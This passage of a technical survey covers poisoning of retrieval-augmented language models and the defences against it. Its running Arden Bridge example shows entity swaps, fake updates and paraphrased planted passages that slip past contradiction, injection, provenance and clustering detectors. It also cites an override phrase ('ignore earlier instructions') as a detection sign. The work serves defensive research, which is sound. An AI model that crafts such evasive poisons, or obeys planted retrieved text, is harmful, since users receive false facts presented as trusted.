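| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models can't distinguish invented news from genuine news. That slightly overstates the result, because if it were true, the two columns would be equal. When told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. So the text contains a signal, but the models apply a poor threshold to it. At the average rates in the table, one invented article among 100 genuine ones would mean about 46 false alarms for each invented article caught.

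The signal nearly vanished when the false article was a genuine one with a single fact changed. A filter built from three of the models removed 99.7% of wholly invented articles but only 35% of the altered ones. It also removed 34% of ordinary genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles. So it removed altered articles no more often than genuine text, as the equal-labels argument predicts for a detector with nothing else to use.

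Without the filter, the altered articles reversed 32% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, while invented articles reversed 74%. The filter reduced the figure for invented articles to 23% but left the figure for altered ones at 32%. Merely rerunning a forecast reversed it 17% of the time, so roughly half of that 32% may be noise.

The models rarely raised or acted on doubts about false passages unless prompted. The single-search forecaster gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of its forecasts, and only 6% of its written explanations questioned whether the event had happened.

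### The Trustworthy RAG evaluation agent

Several kinds of evidence can go into one score. Giri and colleagues, whose support checker caught none of their poisoned cases by itself, built a larger system around it called the Evaluation Agent. Before the language model answers, the agent looks for five signs of poisoning in each retrieved passage:

- telltale phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions
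- odd formatting, such as long runs of capitals or repeated text
- a contradiction between the first and second halves of the passage
- a contradiction with another retrieved passage
- a meaning far from the average of the retrieved passages

These signs give passage i a poison score Pᵢ. The agent averages the scores, giving more weight to passages with a higher retrieval similarity sᵢ:

P = Σᵢ sᵢPᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

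After the model answers, the agent adds a factuality score F, for how well the passages support the answer, and a consistency score C, for how well they agree with one another. The Trust Index is

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

and the agent distrusts the response if T is below 0.5. With this formula alone, even a certain sign of poisoning could lower T by only 0.25. When P is above 0.7, the agent therefore multiplies T by

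1 − 0.4 · (P − 0.7) / 0.3

For example, if P is 0.9 and T is 0.59, the multiplier is 0.733 and the final score is 0.43, which is low enough to raise a warning.

Giri and colleagues tested the agent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each run used 50 questions with clean documents, then the same 50 with 30% of the documents poisoned. That gave about 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

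| Type of poisoning | Poisoned samples caught | Recall (95% interval) | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection: an added command | 15 of 15 | 100% (80–100%) | 1 |
| Contradiction: an added statement that opposes the document | 8 of 15 | 53.3% (30–75%) | 1 |
| Subtle manipulation: false qualifiers or hedging | 3 of 15 | 20% (7–45%) | 0 |
| Entity swap: a different name or number | 0 of 15 | 0% (0–20%) | 0 |
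| A mixture of all four | 6 of 15 | 40% (20–64%) | 0 |

The intervals are very wide, but the difference between the best and worst results is clear enough. The agent is good at noticing text that doesn't belong in a reference document and bad at noticing a wrong fact. Its middling result for contradiction has little to do with a trusted store, because the added statement contradicts the rest of its own document.

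The poison score accounted for most of the detection. By itself, it caught 53.3% of the mixed cases, with 80% precision. The Trust Index caught 13.3% without the multiplier and 40% with it, both at 100% precision. Retrieving five passages instead of three made no difference.

The agent didn't transfer well to other settings. On FEVER it was right 73% of the time, while a system that trusted everything would have been right 85% of the time. With answers from Qwen 3.5 35B it scored 71% on TruthfulQA, because that model's hedged style caused more than 20 false alarms. Choosing a separate threshold for each model reduced this problem, but no threshold can detect a swapped fact that barely changes the score.

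### When an edit removes the contradiction

Giri and colleagues attribute the zero detection rate for entity swaps to the lack of visible traces. Another possible reason is that their test replaces the clean document with the poisoned one, which removes the original fact from the collection. TruthfulQA supplies one short document per question, and the others are about different things, so there is probably nothing left for the false fact to contradict.

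The same thing could happen to the Arden Bridge. If somebody with editing rights changes the opening year from 1974 to 1981 in the only record, the store no longer conflicts with passage A. A contradiction detector would then flag any new passage that gives the correct date.

The result of 0 out of 15 shows that a detector needs an unedited copy of the fact, such as an archived version of the page. It isn't evidence that contradiction detectors miss swapped names and dates when the true version is still available. In the attack that Zou and colleagues studied, for instance, the attacker adds texts and leaves the originals alone.

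A second experiment by Giri and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested the agent on 40 rules for writing secure software and poisoned 12 of them. This time the agent caught 7 of the 12 entity swaps, which they attribute to conflicts between a changed identifier or value and other documents. But it also flagged 17 of the 68 clean samples, so its precision was 29%. This is probably because a contradiction makes a correct rule look as suspicious as the altered one retrieved with it. The agent caught all 12 injected instructions in this test but none of the contradictions or subtle manipulations.

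### Detectors for hidden instructions

The gap between 100% for injected instructions and 0% for swapped facts matters to anyone who already uses a prompt-injection detector. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to label a question and its retrieved text, taken together, as safe, suspicious or malicious. On Rai's own test set, the model caught 99.4% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%.

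Rai then tested the detector on 300 false passages from Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG benchmark. It labelled 298 of them safe, a recall of 0.7%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate on harmless text. A filter that searched for suspicious phrases caught none. Before it was trained to recognise instructions, the same small model had caught 14.3% of the false passages, and Rai suggests that this training narrowed the range of text it flags.

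Rai describes this as a limit of scope, which seems fair. The detector looks for attempts to redirect the assistant, and a fluent false statement about a date contains none. An operator shouldn't count such a tool as protection against false facts, even if its headline recall is high. Giri and colleagues' 40% average could mislead in the same way, since the scores behind it include both a perfect score and a zero.

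### False updates

A contradiction test should let through a claim like passage C, which puts the toll at 5 dollars since March 2026, because tolls do change. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well false passages framed as updates fare against systems built to resolve conflicts. They planted one such passage for each of 300 questions from three standard sets. They tested five language models with three defences (AstuteRAG, FaithfulRAG and MADAM-RAG) on each set, which makes 45 settings.

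The update-style passages had the highest attack success rate in 35 of the 45 cases, averaging 9.7 percentage points more than the strongest earlier attack. A judge model also rated how much each passage conflicted with known facts, from 0 (no conflict) to 3 (direct conflict). The update-style passages averaged 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the question set, while passages from the three earlier attacks averaged 2.0 to 2.9.

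Better retrieval doesn't explain the lead. The retriever returned the update-style passages for 73% to 100% of questions and the PoisonedRAG attack's passages for at least 98%. The lead was larger with AstuteRAG (14.7 points) than with no defence (4.9 points), as one would expect if less conflict helped a passage get past a test for conflict.

But update-style falsehoods don't always succeed. The next table gives their success rates against AstuteRAG, which compares the passages with the model's own knowledge. An attack counts as successful if the response endorses the false answer or treats both answers as plausible.

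| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 19% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 30% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61% | 72% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 77% | 69% |

The low success rates of 8% to 23% against GPT-5.2 depend on the defence as well as the model. Under FaithfulRAG, which tries to keep answers faithful to the retrieved text, the same passages succeeded against GPT-5.2 63% to 87% of the time. On HotpotQA with AstuteRAG, an older attack with much more open conflict succeeded against GPT-5.2 41% of the time, compared with 23% for the updates. A low level of conflict therefore helps an attack on average, but not in every case.

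DeepSeek-V3.2's figures of 51% to 72% may be high partly because Wang and colleagues also used that model to produce the passages and judge the answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B did even worse and wasn't used for either task.

These results are only a rough measure of non-contradicting fabrications. Wang and colleagues classified just 93 of the 300 questions as about things that change over time. The rest had fixed answers, such as the date of a past event. A "revised" date still contradicts the stored one under the definition used here, even if it comes with a smooth explanation. Averaged over the five models, success rates against AstuteRAG were 34% to 53% on questions about changing facts, 38% to 53% on questions with fixed answers that new evidence could revise, and 21% to 40% on questions with answers fixed by definition or scope. Presenting a claim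 as an update apparently makes it more persuasive even when the fact can't have changed.

The experiment also includes no true updates. GPT-5.2 may have resisted the false ones because it detected something wrong with them, or because AstuteRAG led it to favour its internal knowledge. In the second case, it would also reject a true report of a new toll and tell a driver that the toll is still 2 dollars. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a matched set of real changes from after the model's training, to compare how often it rejects true updates with how often it rejects false ones.

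### Why agreement among passages can mislead

Several sources that agree are usually better evidence than one, but only if they could have disagreed. Suppose an honest source would name Tom Reyes as a designer 80% of the time if he was one and 10% of the time if he wasn't. One such report multiplies the odds that he was a designer by 8, and three independent reports multiply them by 8³, or 512. If all three copy the same original, together they multiply the odds by only 8. If one person planted all three and would have done so whatever the truth, the odds don't change.

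The labels are the same in all these cases because each passage entails the others' claim that Reyes was a designer. A majority test therefore treats each case as three independent reports. MIRAGE, for example, raises a claim's score for every other claim that supports it. An attacker who plants several passages can thus escape such a test and also use it to raise the false claim's credibility.

The wording of the planted passages also matters. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the right answer and two were ordinary search results. When the planted passages were near-copies of one another, the model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions. When they made the same claim in different words, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because the passages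 looked like separate sources.

With the near-copies, the model answered only 16.4% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 19.2% with varied wording. It mostly refused to answer or gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. The attack success rate counts neither outcome, so a defence judged by that rate alone can look better than it is.

A filter that flagged passages with at least 60% of their words in common caught all the near-copies and none of the varied ones. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of planted evidence in fact-checking systems, also found shared wording to be of limited use for detection. Comparing meaning worked much better in Lee and Kim's test, where one threshold caught 85.8% of the varied groups and flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic. Another threshold caught 98.6% of the varied groups but flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs. Ten retrieved passages form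 45 pairs, so even a low false-alarm rate per pair can affect many questions.

Splitting up the collection gives only limited protection. Zhang and Stadie divided their news archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each, and reported the median. A single invented article could affect only one of the eight forecasts, and 15% of opposing forecasts changed sides, about what chance would produce. With four articles about the same invented event, 38% did. Adding the fabrication filter to each part stopped the four-article attack, but sixteen altered copies of a genuine article defeated the combined defence. Even with no attack, this defence discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions.

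### Detecting coordination from embeddings

If planted passages have to agree with one another and match the question, the retriever's vectors for them should lie close together. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) uses this pattern in a detector called CoordGuard, which treats a tight group of relevant passages as suspicious. This is nearly the reverse of a majority vote, which accepts the answer that most passages support.

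In their experiments, a few planted texts could become a majority of what the model read. They added three for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, and the system passed the five best passages to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. At least one planted passage reached the model for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%. A majority rule, which ReliabilityRAG is equivalent to for short answers like these, kept attack success to 23% when one planted passage got through, but success rose to 52% with two and 59% with three. Two planted passages that agree can be the largest group among the five, though not a majority, if the other three are vague or give different answers.

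This shows how easily a real search can break the condition for Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG guarantee, which is that no more than a fifth of the passages that yield an answer are planted. It doesn't refute the guarantee itself.

CoordGuard begins with two similarities. Sᵢⱼ measures how alike passages i and j are, and sᵢ measures how closely passage i matches the question. Each pair gets the weight

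Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ · min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

which is high only if the passages resemble each other and both match the question. The system links pairs whose weight is well above the median for that question, and linked passages form groups. It then scores each group as

Φ = average similarity · average match with the question · ln(1 + number of passages)

and removes the group with the highest score. Suppose three passages name Reyes and two name Hart, with an average similarity of 0.9 and an average match of 0.85 in both groups. The Reyes group scores 1.06 and the Hart group 0.84, so CoordGuard removes the Reyes passages. If three honest passages named Hart and two planted ones named Reyes, the same arithmetic would remove the honest ones.

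Li and colleagues tested the effect of group size by keeping the questions and honest passages fixed and changing the number of planted passages.

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

The detector is weakest against a lone passage, which has no other passages to form a group with. A less tightly coordinated set of passages also got past the detector more often, with a success rate of 29%.

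In the main experiment, CoordGuard cut attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. Removing the same number of passages at random left it at 47%, so the choice of passages matters. CoordGuard also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the cases where accuracy fell, it had deleted the only source of evidence for the answer. It removed passages for 92% of poisoned questions and 90% of clean ones. The presence of a tight group is therefore almost no evidence of an attack, since honest passages about the same fact form groups too.

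A gentler version acts only when Φ is unusually high compared with clean searches. When set to act on about 10% of clean questions, it acted on 51% of poisoned ones. At that setting, attack success was 32.5% and clean accuracy was 30.8%, close to the undefended level. This is better than flagging poisoned and clean questions at the same rate, and the improvement comes from information that the labels leave out.

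Removing a false answer doesn't supply the true one, though. On questions where the attack had succeeded, the model gave the right answer 21% of the time after CoordGuard's deletions and a different wrong answer 61% of the time. When Li and colleagues replaced the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones known to be free of planted text, the share of right answers rose to 40%. An operator who doesn't know which passages are clean would need another reason to trust the replacements.

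## Judging competing passages by date, source and rival claims

A true passage and a false one can have the same logical relation to the stored passages, so a system needs other information to choose between them. It can often find out what period a claim covers, who published it and which other claims it competes with. An attacker can fake some of this information, so it matters how the system uses it.

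### Dates that let both tolls stand

A validity interval is the period during which a fact held. In the Arden Bridge store, the toll of 2 dollars could have the interval [2019, March 2026) and passage C's toll of 5 dollars the interval [March 2026, ∞), where a round bracket excludes the end point. The store can then keep both figures, so a driver who asks about today gets 5 dollars and a historian who asks about 2020 gets 2 dollars.

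Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, define conflict this way for the memory of personal assistants. Two facts r₁ and r₂ conflict when

V(r₁) ∩ V(r₂) ≠ ∅ and f(r₁) ⊥ f(r₂)

Here V is a fact's validity interval, f returns a value that must be unique at any one time, and ⊥ means that two values exclude each other. For example, a person can't be in two cities at once. If the records give only the day, the system reports a potential conflict, because the person could have travelled that evening.

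This test gives the same results as the earlier checklist for passages A and B, but passage C is harder to judge. The store has a toll for 2019 but no end date for it. Cheng, Hu and colleagues leave an unknown end date open, to mean "still true as far as known", so the old toll overlaps with the one in passage C and the test reports a conflict. The system can remove the overlap by ending the old toll in March 2026, but only passage C supports that date.

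When two facts conflict, the proposed system does not count later arrival as evidence for either one. If both have strong records behind them, it would ask the user. This is still only a design, because the search layer exists but the conflict detector has not been built.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) presents a simpler rule, built into a system called MemStrata. When a new fact has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, MemStrata ends the old value's validity interval and starts one for the new value. The old value stays on record but no longer appears in search results. Yadav tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on short statements about software, such as one giving a port number that later changes. The last two columns give the share of questions answered with the outdated value when the standard system had to answer.

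| What changed | Correct, standard RAG | Correct, MemStrata | Outdated, standard RAG | Outdated, MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names | 43% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| Settings | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Standard RAG did badly because it retrieved both values, and nothing in the text showed which was newer. MemStrata used the order of arrival to decide. But the newer statement was true in all of these tests, and a false update would have ended the true value's validity interval in the same way.

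The rule also depends on storing each fact in the right place. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory system that stored a permanent allergy in a slot for the user's state of health. The slot could hold only one value, so a passing cold later replaced the allergy. If the Arden archive had a similar slot for "designer", passage B would overwrite Lena Hart's name.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) proves that doing without slots doesn't solve the problem, using reasoning much like the equal-labels argument. Two pairs of memories can have the same similarity, age and category even though only one pair concerns the same thing, so a rule that doesn't use slots must replace a memory in both cases or in neither.

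### Why the newest claim shouldn't always win

An attacker can exploit a system that prefers the newest passage. If the system uses the date written in the text, the attacker can write any date. If it uses the date of arrival, a passage planted in an existing store will be newer than the record it contradicts. An operator gains little by restoring the original record, because the attacker can plant the false passage again the next day.

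Language models may favour a passage because it has a recent date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to choose the better passage from pairs that people had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. The models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average.

In a separate test with longer lists and seven models, all now old, invented dates moved individual passages by as many as 95 places, though the average move was about 2 to 5. Some of that movement may come from ranking the list a second time, an effect the test doesn't separate from that of the dates.

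One remedy is to let a newer value replace the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a memory for coding assistants. It ranks the user, tool output and code changes as most trusted, documents as less trusted, and the assistant's own statements as least trusted.

In one example for LEDGER, the user states on day 1 that a service runs on version 14 of a database. A README file gives version 12 on day 3, and a migration log gives version 16 on day 9. LEDGER marks the README's value as disputed and never retrieves it, but it accepts the log's value. On day 10, it therefore returns version 16 as the current version and version 14 as the version on day 6.

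On a simulated workload that Islam and colleagues built themselves, a version of LEDGER that could also search the raw conversation answered 91.1% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that read the whole history.

If the 2019 toll came from the bridge authority and C came from an unknown website, the same rule would mark C as disputed. That is the right result if C is a lie, but if the toll has gone up, drivers will keep hearing 2 dollars until the authority's own notice arrives. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, since a newer, correct document can't override an older statement by the user.

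*DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of speech agents, uses a weaker condition. A later mention replaces a stored value only if the system classifies it as an update. This prevents accidental replacements, but a planted passage can be written to look like an update, as C may have been.

Another approach counts recency as one factor among several. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give each claim the score

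Ψ = (R + C + T) / 3

R is recency, which halves every 24 hours by default. C is the strength of the evidence the system has checked, and T is the source's record of accuracy on that kind of subject. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps the old claim active and stores the new one as pending.

An official toll record from 2019 with an evidence score of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.8 has a recency near zero, so its Ψ is 0.57. A new claim with the weakest evidence (0.1) from an unknown source (0.5) has a recency of 1 and a Ψ of 0.53. The gap is under 0.05, and the claim gets that close only because it is new. A longer half-life would widen this gap, but genuine updates would then take longer to outrank the records they replace.

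Jlassi and colleagues compared their rule with "last write wins" on 495 web questions and 3,456 synthetic cases. In the table, a wrong overwrite means that the system chose a wrong value when the right one was available.

| Test and rule | Cases decided | Right | Wrong overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, last write wins | 443 | 170 | 54 |
| Web questions, scoring | 102 | 43 | 4 |
| Synthetic cases, last write wins | 3,337 | 1,963 | 777 |
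| Synthetic cases, scoring | 1,995 | 1,380 | 254 |

On the web questions, scoring avoided 50 wrong overwrites but gave 127 fewer right answers. On the synthetic cases, it avoided 523 wrong overwrites but gave 583 fewer right answers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong value is than a missing one. Neither test included an attacker who chose the dates. On the web questions, every claim had the same recency and trust, so only the evidence could affect how they ranked.

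### Checking where a passage came from

Trust in a source helps only if the system can identify the source. Provenance is the record of where a document came from and who has changed it. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a provenance system for government agencies. Each agency signs its documents with a secret key, and the system rejects any document whose signature doesn't match.

RAGShield also gives each source a trust value τ, from 1.0 for laws and regulations to 0.1 for unsigned text. It scores each document by multiplying its similarity to the question by τ. An agency page with a similarity of 0.7 and a τ of 0.8 scores 0.56, while an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.09.

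A signature does not protect against an employee with a valid key, so RAGShield compares each new document with those already in the collection. It flags the document if it closely resembles an official one without being nearly identical, if too few existing documents resemble it, or if it is far from the average for its topic.

Patil tested the system with 500 passages from Natural Questions, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives attack success rates.

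| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned documents from outside | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged signatures | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Text hidden inside files | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New documents from an insider | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, by an insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

The signature results are expected, since an attacker who can't sign documents can't add any. The zeros for insiders are less convincing, because RAGShield's "contradiction" check measures only similarity. It would probably flag an honest notice of a new toll, which would be similar but not identical to the old one.

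Patil reports a false-alarm rate of 0%, even when the threshold for being far from the topic's average was strict enough that it should have flagged many honest documents. This is probably because these checks skip the original 500 passages, and Patil describes no honest new documents in the test.

Patil also tested an attack meant to get past RAGShield, in which an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had a single number changed, such as 1788 to 1789. It succeeded on 17.5% of questions because RAGShield treats existing documents as its baseline and so never checked the altered ones. False information already in the baseline can also let attacks by new documents succeed. These attacks still failed when 2% of the baseline was false, but they succeeded 5.7% of the time at 5% and 12.9% at 10% or more.

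To deal with replaced documents, Patil proposes recording a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. *ContextNest* (2026) also links the fingerprints of successive versions, so altering an old version breaks every later link. If somebody changed the Arden Bridge's opening year in the archive, the operator would at least know that the text had been edited and could compare the two versions.

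A valid record of origin doesn't prove that a document is true. *MutMem-V2* (2026) uses cryptography to authorise changes to an agent's memory, but explicitly excludes truth from what it proves. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent acts on a policy that its operator has withdrawn. The policy passes every provenance check because it did come from the operator. The bridge authority's old toll notice would pass for the same reason.

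### Confirmation from independent sources

A second source is useful if its information was gathered separately. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tests this by tracing each source's support for a claim to its origin, which it calls the evidence root. If three websites name Tom Reyes and all rely on one press release, they share a root and count as one source. An engineer's signed drawing in a city archive would be a second root.

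This test can detect copying but may miss collusion. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that separate outlets can coordinate on a false claim without copying one another. An attacker could invent a press release for one website and an interview for another, and both would look like original sources. The system then has to check whether the press office and the interviewee exist.

Having more models read the same passages doesn't add sources. When *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave models from three vendors the same fully poisoned passages, the models' agreement was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time.

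Models give some weight to sources even when not told to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when a social media claim appeared twice under the same account name, support shifted towards it by an average of 30 percentage points, and every model preferred it to the government's version.

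When two different accounts each had a copy, the effect was slightly larger (34 points). When a single copy appeared under both account names, the effect was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Extra training combined with a suitable prompt cut the effect by up to 79% in one small model. Removing duplicate text before the model reads it would be simpler, but it wouldn't catch the same false claim in different words.

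### Showing the rivals instead of a winner

All of these rules are meant to select one of the competing passages before the evidence reaches the model. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested whether a memory system should make that choice at all. Their system, DebateGraph, turns long conversations into triples of subject, relation and value. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b read the facts retrieved for a question and debate the question for two rounds, and then a judge writes the answer.

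For each of 122 questions, Khan and colleagues planted a false fact with the same subject and relation as the right answer. The false value was of a plausible type and was dated 30 days after the true one. All the relations were single-valued, so the planted facts resemble passages A and C more than B or D.

DebateGraph first tries to keep false facts out with a write gate, which gives each incoming fact the score

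ρ = c · b · (1 − γ)

Here c is the writer's credibility, b measures how well the fact connects with what the graph already contains, and γ is a penalty for contradicting a stored fact. The gate accepts a fact if its score is at least the median score of previously accepted facts. It rejected none of the 122 false facts.

Khan and colleagues then made three repairs. They scored old and new facts against the same complete graph, compared replacements only with earlier replacements, and made the penalty depend on how well supported the old fact was. Only the penalty change had any effect, and the gate still rejected just 3 of the 122.

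The gate failed because it scored each claim alone. Every false value was the name of something already in the graph, but only 53% of the right answers were. A false claim made from familiar names therefore looked better connected than a true claim that introduced a new name. After the repairs, the false facts scored 0.44 and repetitions of known truths scored 0.83, both above the threshold of about 0.2. A higher threshold would have blocked the false facts, but also many true facts on their first appearance. Comparing each new claim with the stored answer to the same question would have made use of the gap between 0.44 and 0.83, which a single threshold for all facts does not.

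After retrieval, DebateGraph groups rival values for the same question and ranks them, first by whether they are still valid, then by date, trust score and number of supporting writers. The main experiment compared passing only the top claim to the debate with passing the whole ranked list, including each claim's writer, trust score and amount of evidence.

| | Top claim only | All ranked rivals |
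|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| Successful attacks | 22 of 122 | 7 of 122 |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

F1 here measures the word overlap between the answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The gain of 0.340 has a 95% interval of 0.267 to 0.414, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The attack succeeded on 16 questions only when the debate included a single claim, and on one question only when the debate included all of them.

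Khan and colleagues nearly missed this effect because their original plan limited the search to 40 facts per question. At that limit, the search found the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 questions. The F1 gain on poisoned questions was 0.084, and attacks fell from 5 to 3, which could easily be chance. With a limit of 200 facts, the search found the contradiction for 40 of the 51.

Part of the large gain comes from comparison with a weak baseline. The ranking favours later dates, and the false claim always had the later date, so the version with one claim often left the true claim out of the debate. Even then, the attacker's answer appeared only 22 times, and the low F1 shows that most of the other answers were wrong too. Much of the improvement must therefore come from showing the models a correct answer that the one-claim version omitted. A store that ranked claims by source might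 be a stronger baseline.

Switching on the write gate in these conditions lowered F1 by 0.075 and raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 9. The gate rejected 3 facts but also marked 123 stored facts as out of date, including true ones.

In a second test on Wikipedia passages, showing the rivals raised F1 by 0.111 on the 33 questions where a conflict reached the debate, but there was no clear gain across all 100 questions. Letting the models read entire conversations gave better answers than any form of retrieval but used about 13 times as many tokens. Khan and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-120b, so a different model might use the list better or worse.

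### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

A model can receive both claims, mention the disagreement in its answer and still repeat the false one. For example, the answer might mention that sources differ on the Arden Bridge toll and then advise a driver to bring 2 dollars, without explaining the choice.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, call this the monitoring–control gap. They wrote six conversations about subjects such as health and finance. Retrieved documents, some of them misleading, accumulated over four turns. The third turn asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and the fourth asked for a recommendation.

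| Model | Acknowledged the conflict | Dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |

These figures are rough. The automated judge flagged nearly three times as many dangerous answers as people did, often because it misclassified a discussion of risk as bad advice. The researchers detected acknowledgement by searching for keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches.

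The human labels, which two annotators gave to 450 pairs of responses, are better evidence. Each of the four models made dangerous recommendations about as often in conversations where it had acknowledged the conflict as in those where it hadn't. The shares differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

When instructions allowed Qwen2.5-32B to express uncertainty, the share of its responses that acknowledged the conflict rose from 43% to 92%, but dangerous recommendations fell only from 94% to 87%, according to an automated judge. The same instructions worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of recommendations that people rated dangerous fell from 15% to 8%.

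These models are small and old, but the gap hasn't disappeared. In Xu's fact-checking test, GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes picked a side on claims even though it could recognise evidence for and against them.

Yu, Xing and several of the same colleagues tried a structural remedy in *Cordon-MAS* (2026). They first told DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text. On two question sets, this instruction cut the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim from 34% to 24%. The paper also reports that 82% of answers to poisoned questions were "I don't know". The two shares add up to 106%, so the judge probably counted some hedged refusals as endorsements, and 24% may be too high.

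Cordon-MAS itself never lets the model that writes the answer read the retrieved passages. One agent turns them into short factual claims, and another gives each claim the risk score

R = I · (1 − S)

I is how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects any claim with R above 0.65. Another agent decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

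Over five question sets, attacks on Cordon-MAS succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for standard RAG. However, Cordon-MAS also refused 40% of questions when nothing was poisoned. It correctly answered about 49% of all clean questions, compared with 53% for standard RAG, so it lost few correct answers and avoided many wrong ones. When several planted documents supported one another, they got past the risk score 70.3% of the time.

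Passage D shows what causes the refusals. If a driver asks about the 2021 inspection, D supplies the whole answer, so I is close to 1. No other document mentions the inspection, so S is 0 and R is close to 1. The system therefore rejects D even if the cracks are real.

### The cost of each response

A system that can't settle a conflict can reject the new passage, keep both claims in the store, show the disagreement to the reader, or decline to answer. The table gives the main drawback of each option for the Arden Bridge.

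| Passage | Reject it | Keep both | Show the disagreement | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1981 | Preserves any error in the 1974 record | The store knowingly holds a false date | The reader must weigh two dates | The reader loses a date that is probably right |
| B: Tom Reyes designed it | May erase a real partner | May credit a stranger | Spreads his name even if the claim is false | Withholds Hart, whom B doesn't dispute |
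| C: toll of 5 dollars since March 2026 | A driver may arrive 3 dollars short | A lie may become the current toll | The driver must plan for both | The driver has no figure at all |
| D: cracks found in 2021 | May hide a real danger | An unconfirmed report may pass for fact | There is no rival claim to show | May hide a real danger |

For C, showing the disagreement is clearly best. An answer such as "2 dollars in 2019; one unconfirmed source gives 5 dollars since March 2026" lets the driver bring 5 dollars, which does almost no harm if the claim is false. For A, the operator should keep the disputed date out of ordinary answers and look for the original opening notice, since at least one of the two dates must be wrong.

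Keeping both claims works for B, as long as each name is stored with its source. If the store lists only "Hart, Reyes", the reader can't tell that just one passage supports the second name. Storing more versions can also confuse the model that reads them. In *Ground Truth First*, a system correctly answered 79 of 81 questions about earlier values when each current record included its history as a sentence, and 72 when the old values were separate entries.

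LEDGER's rule for a subject with no current value is a reasonable starting point for D. It holds a claim from a low-trust source as unconfirmed until a trusted source states the same thing. But LEDGER doesn't retrieve unconfirmed claims, so a report of a possible crack in a bridge would stay hidden until a trusted source, such as an inspector, reported it too. The system should instead send the claim to someone who can check it, and tell anyone who asks about the bridge's condition that an unconfirmed report exists.

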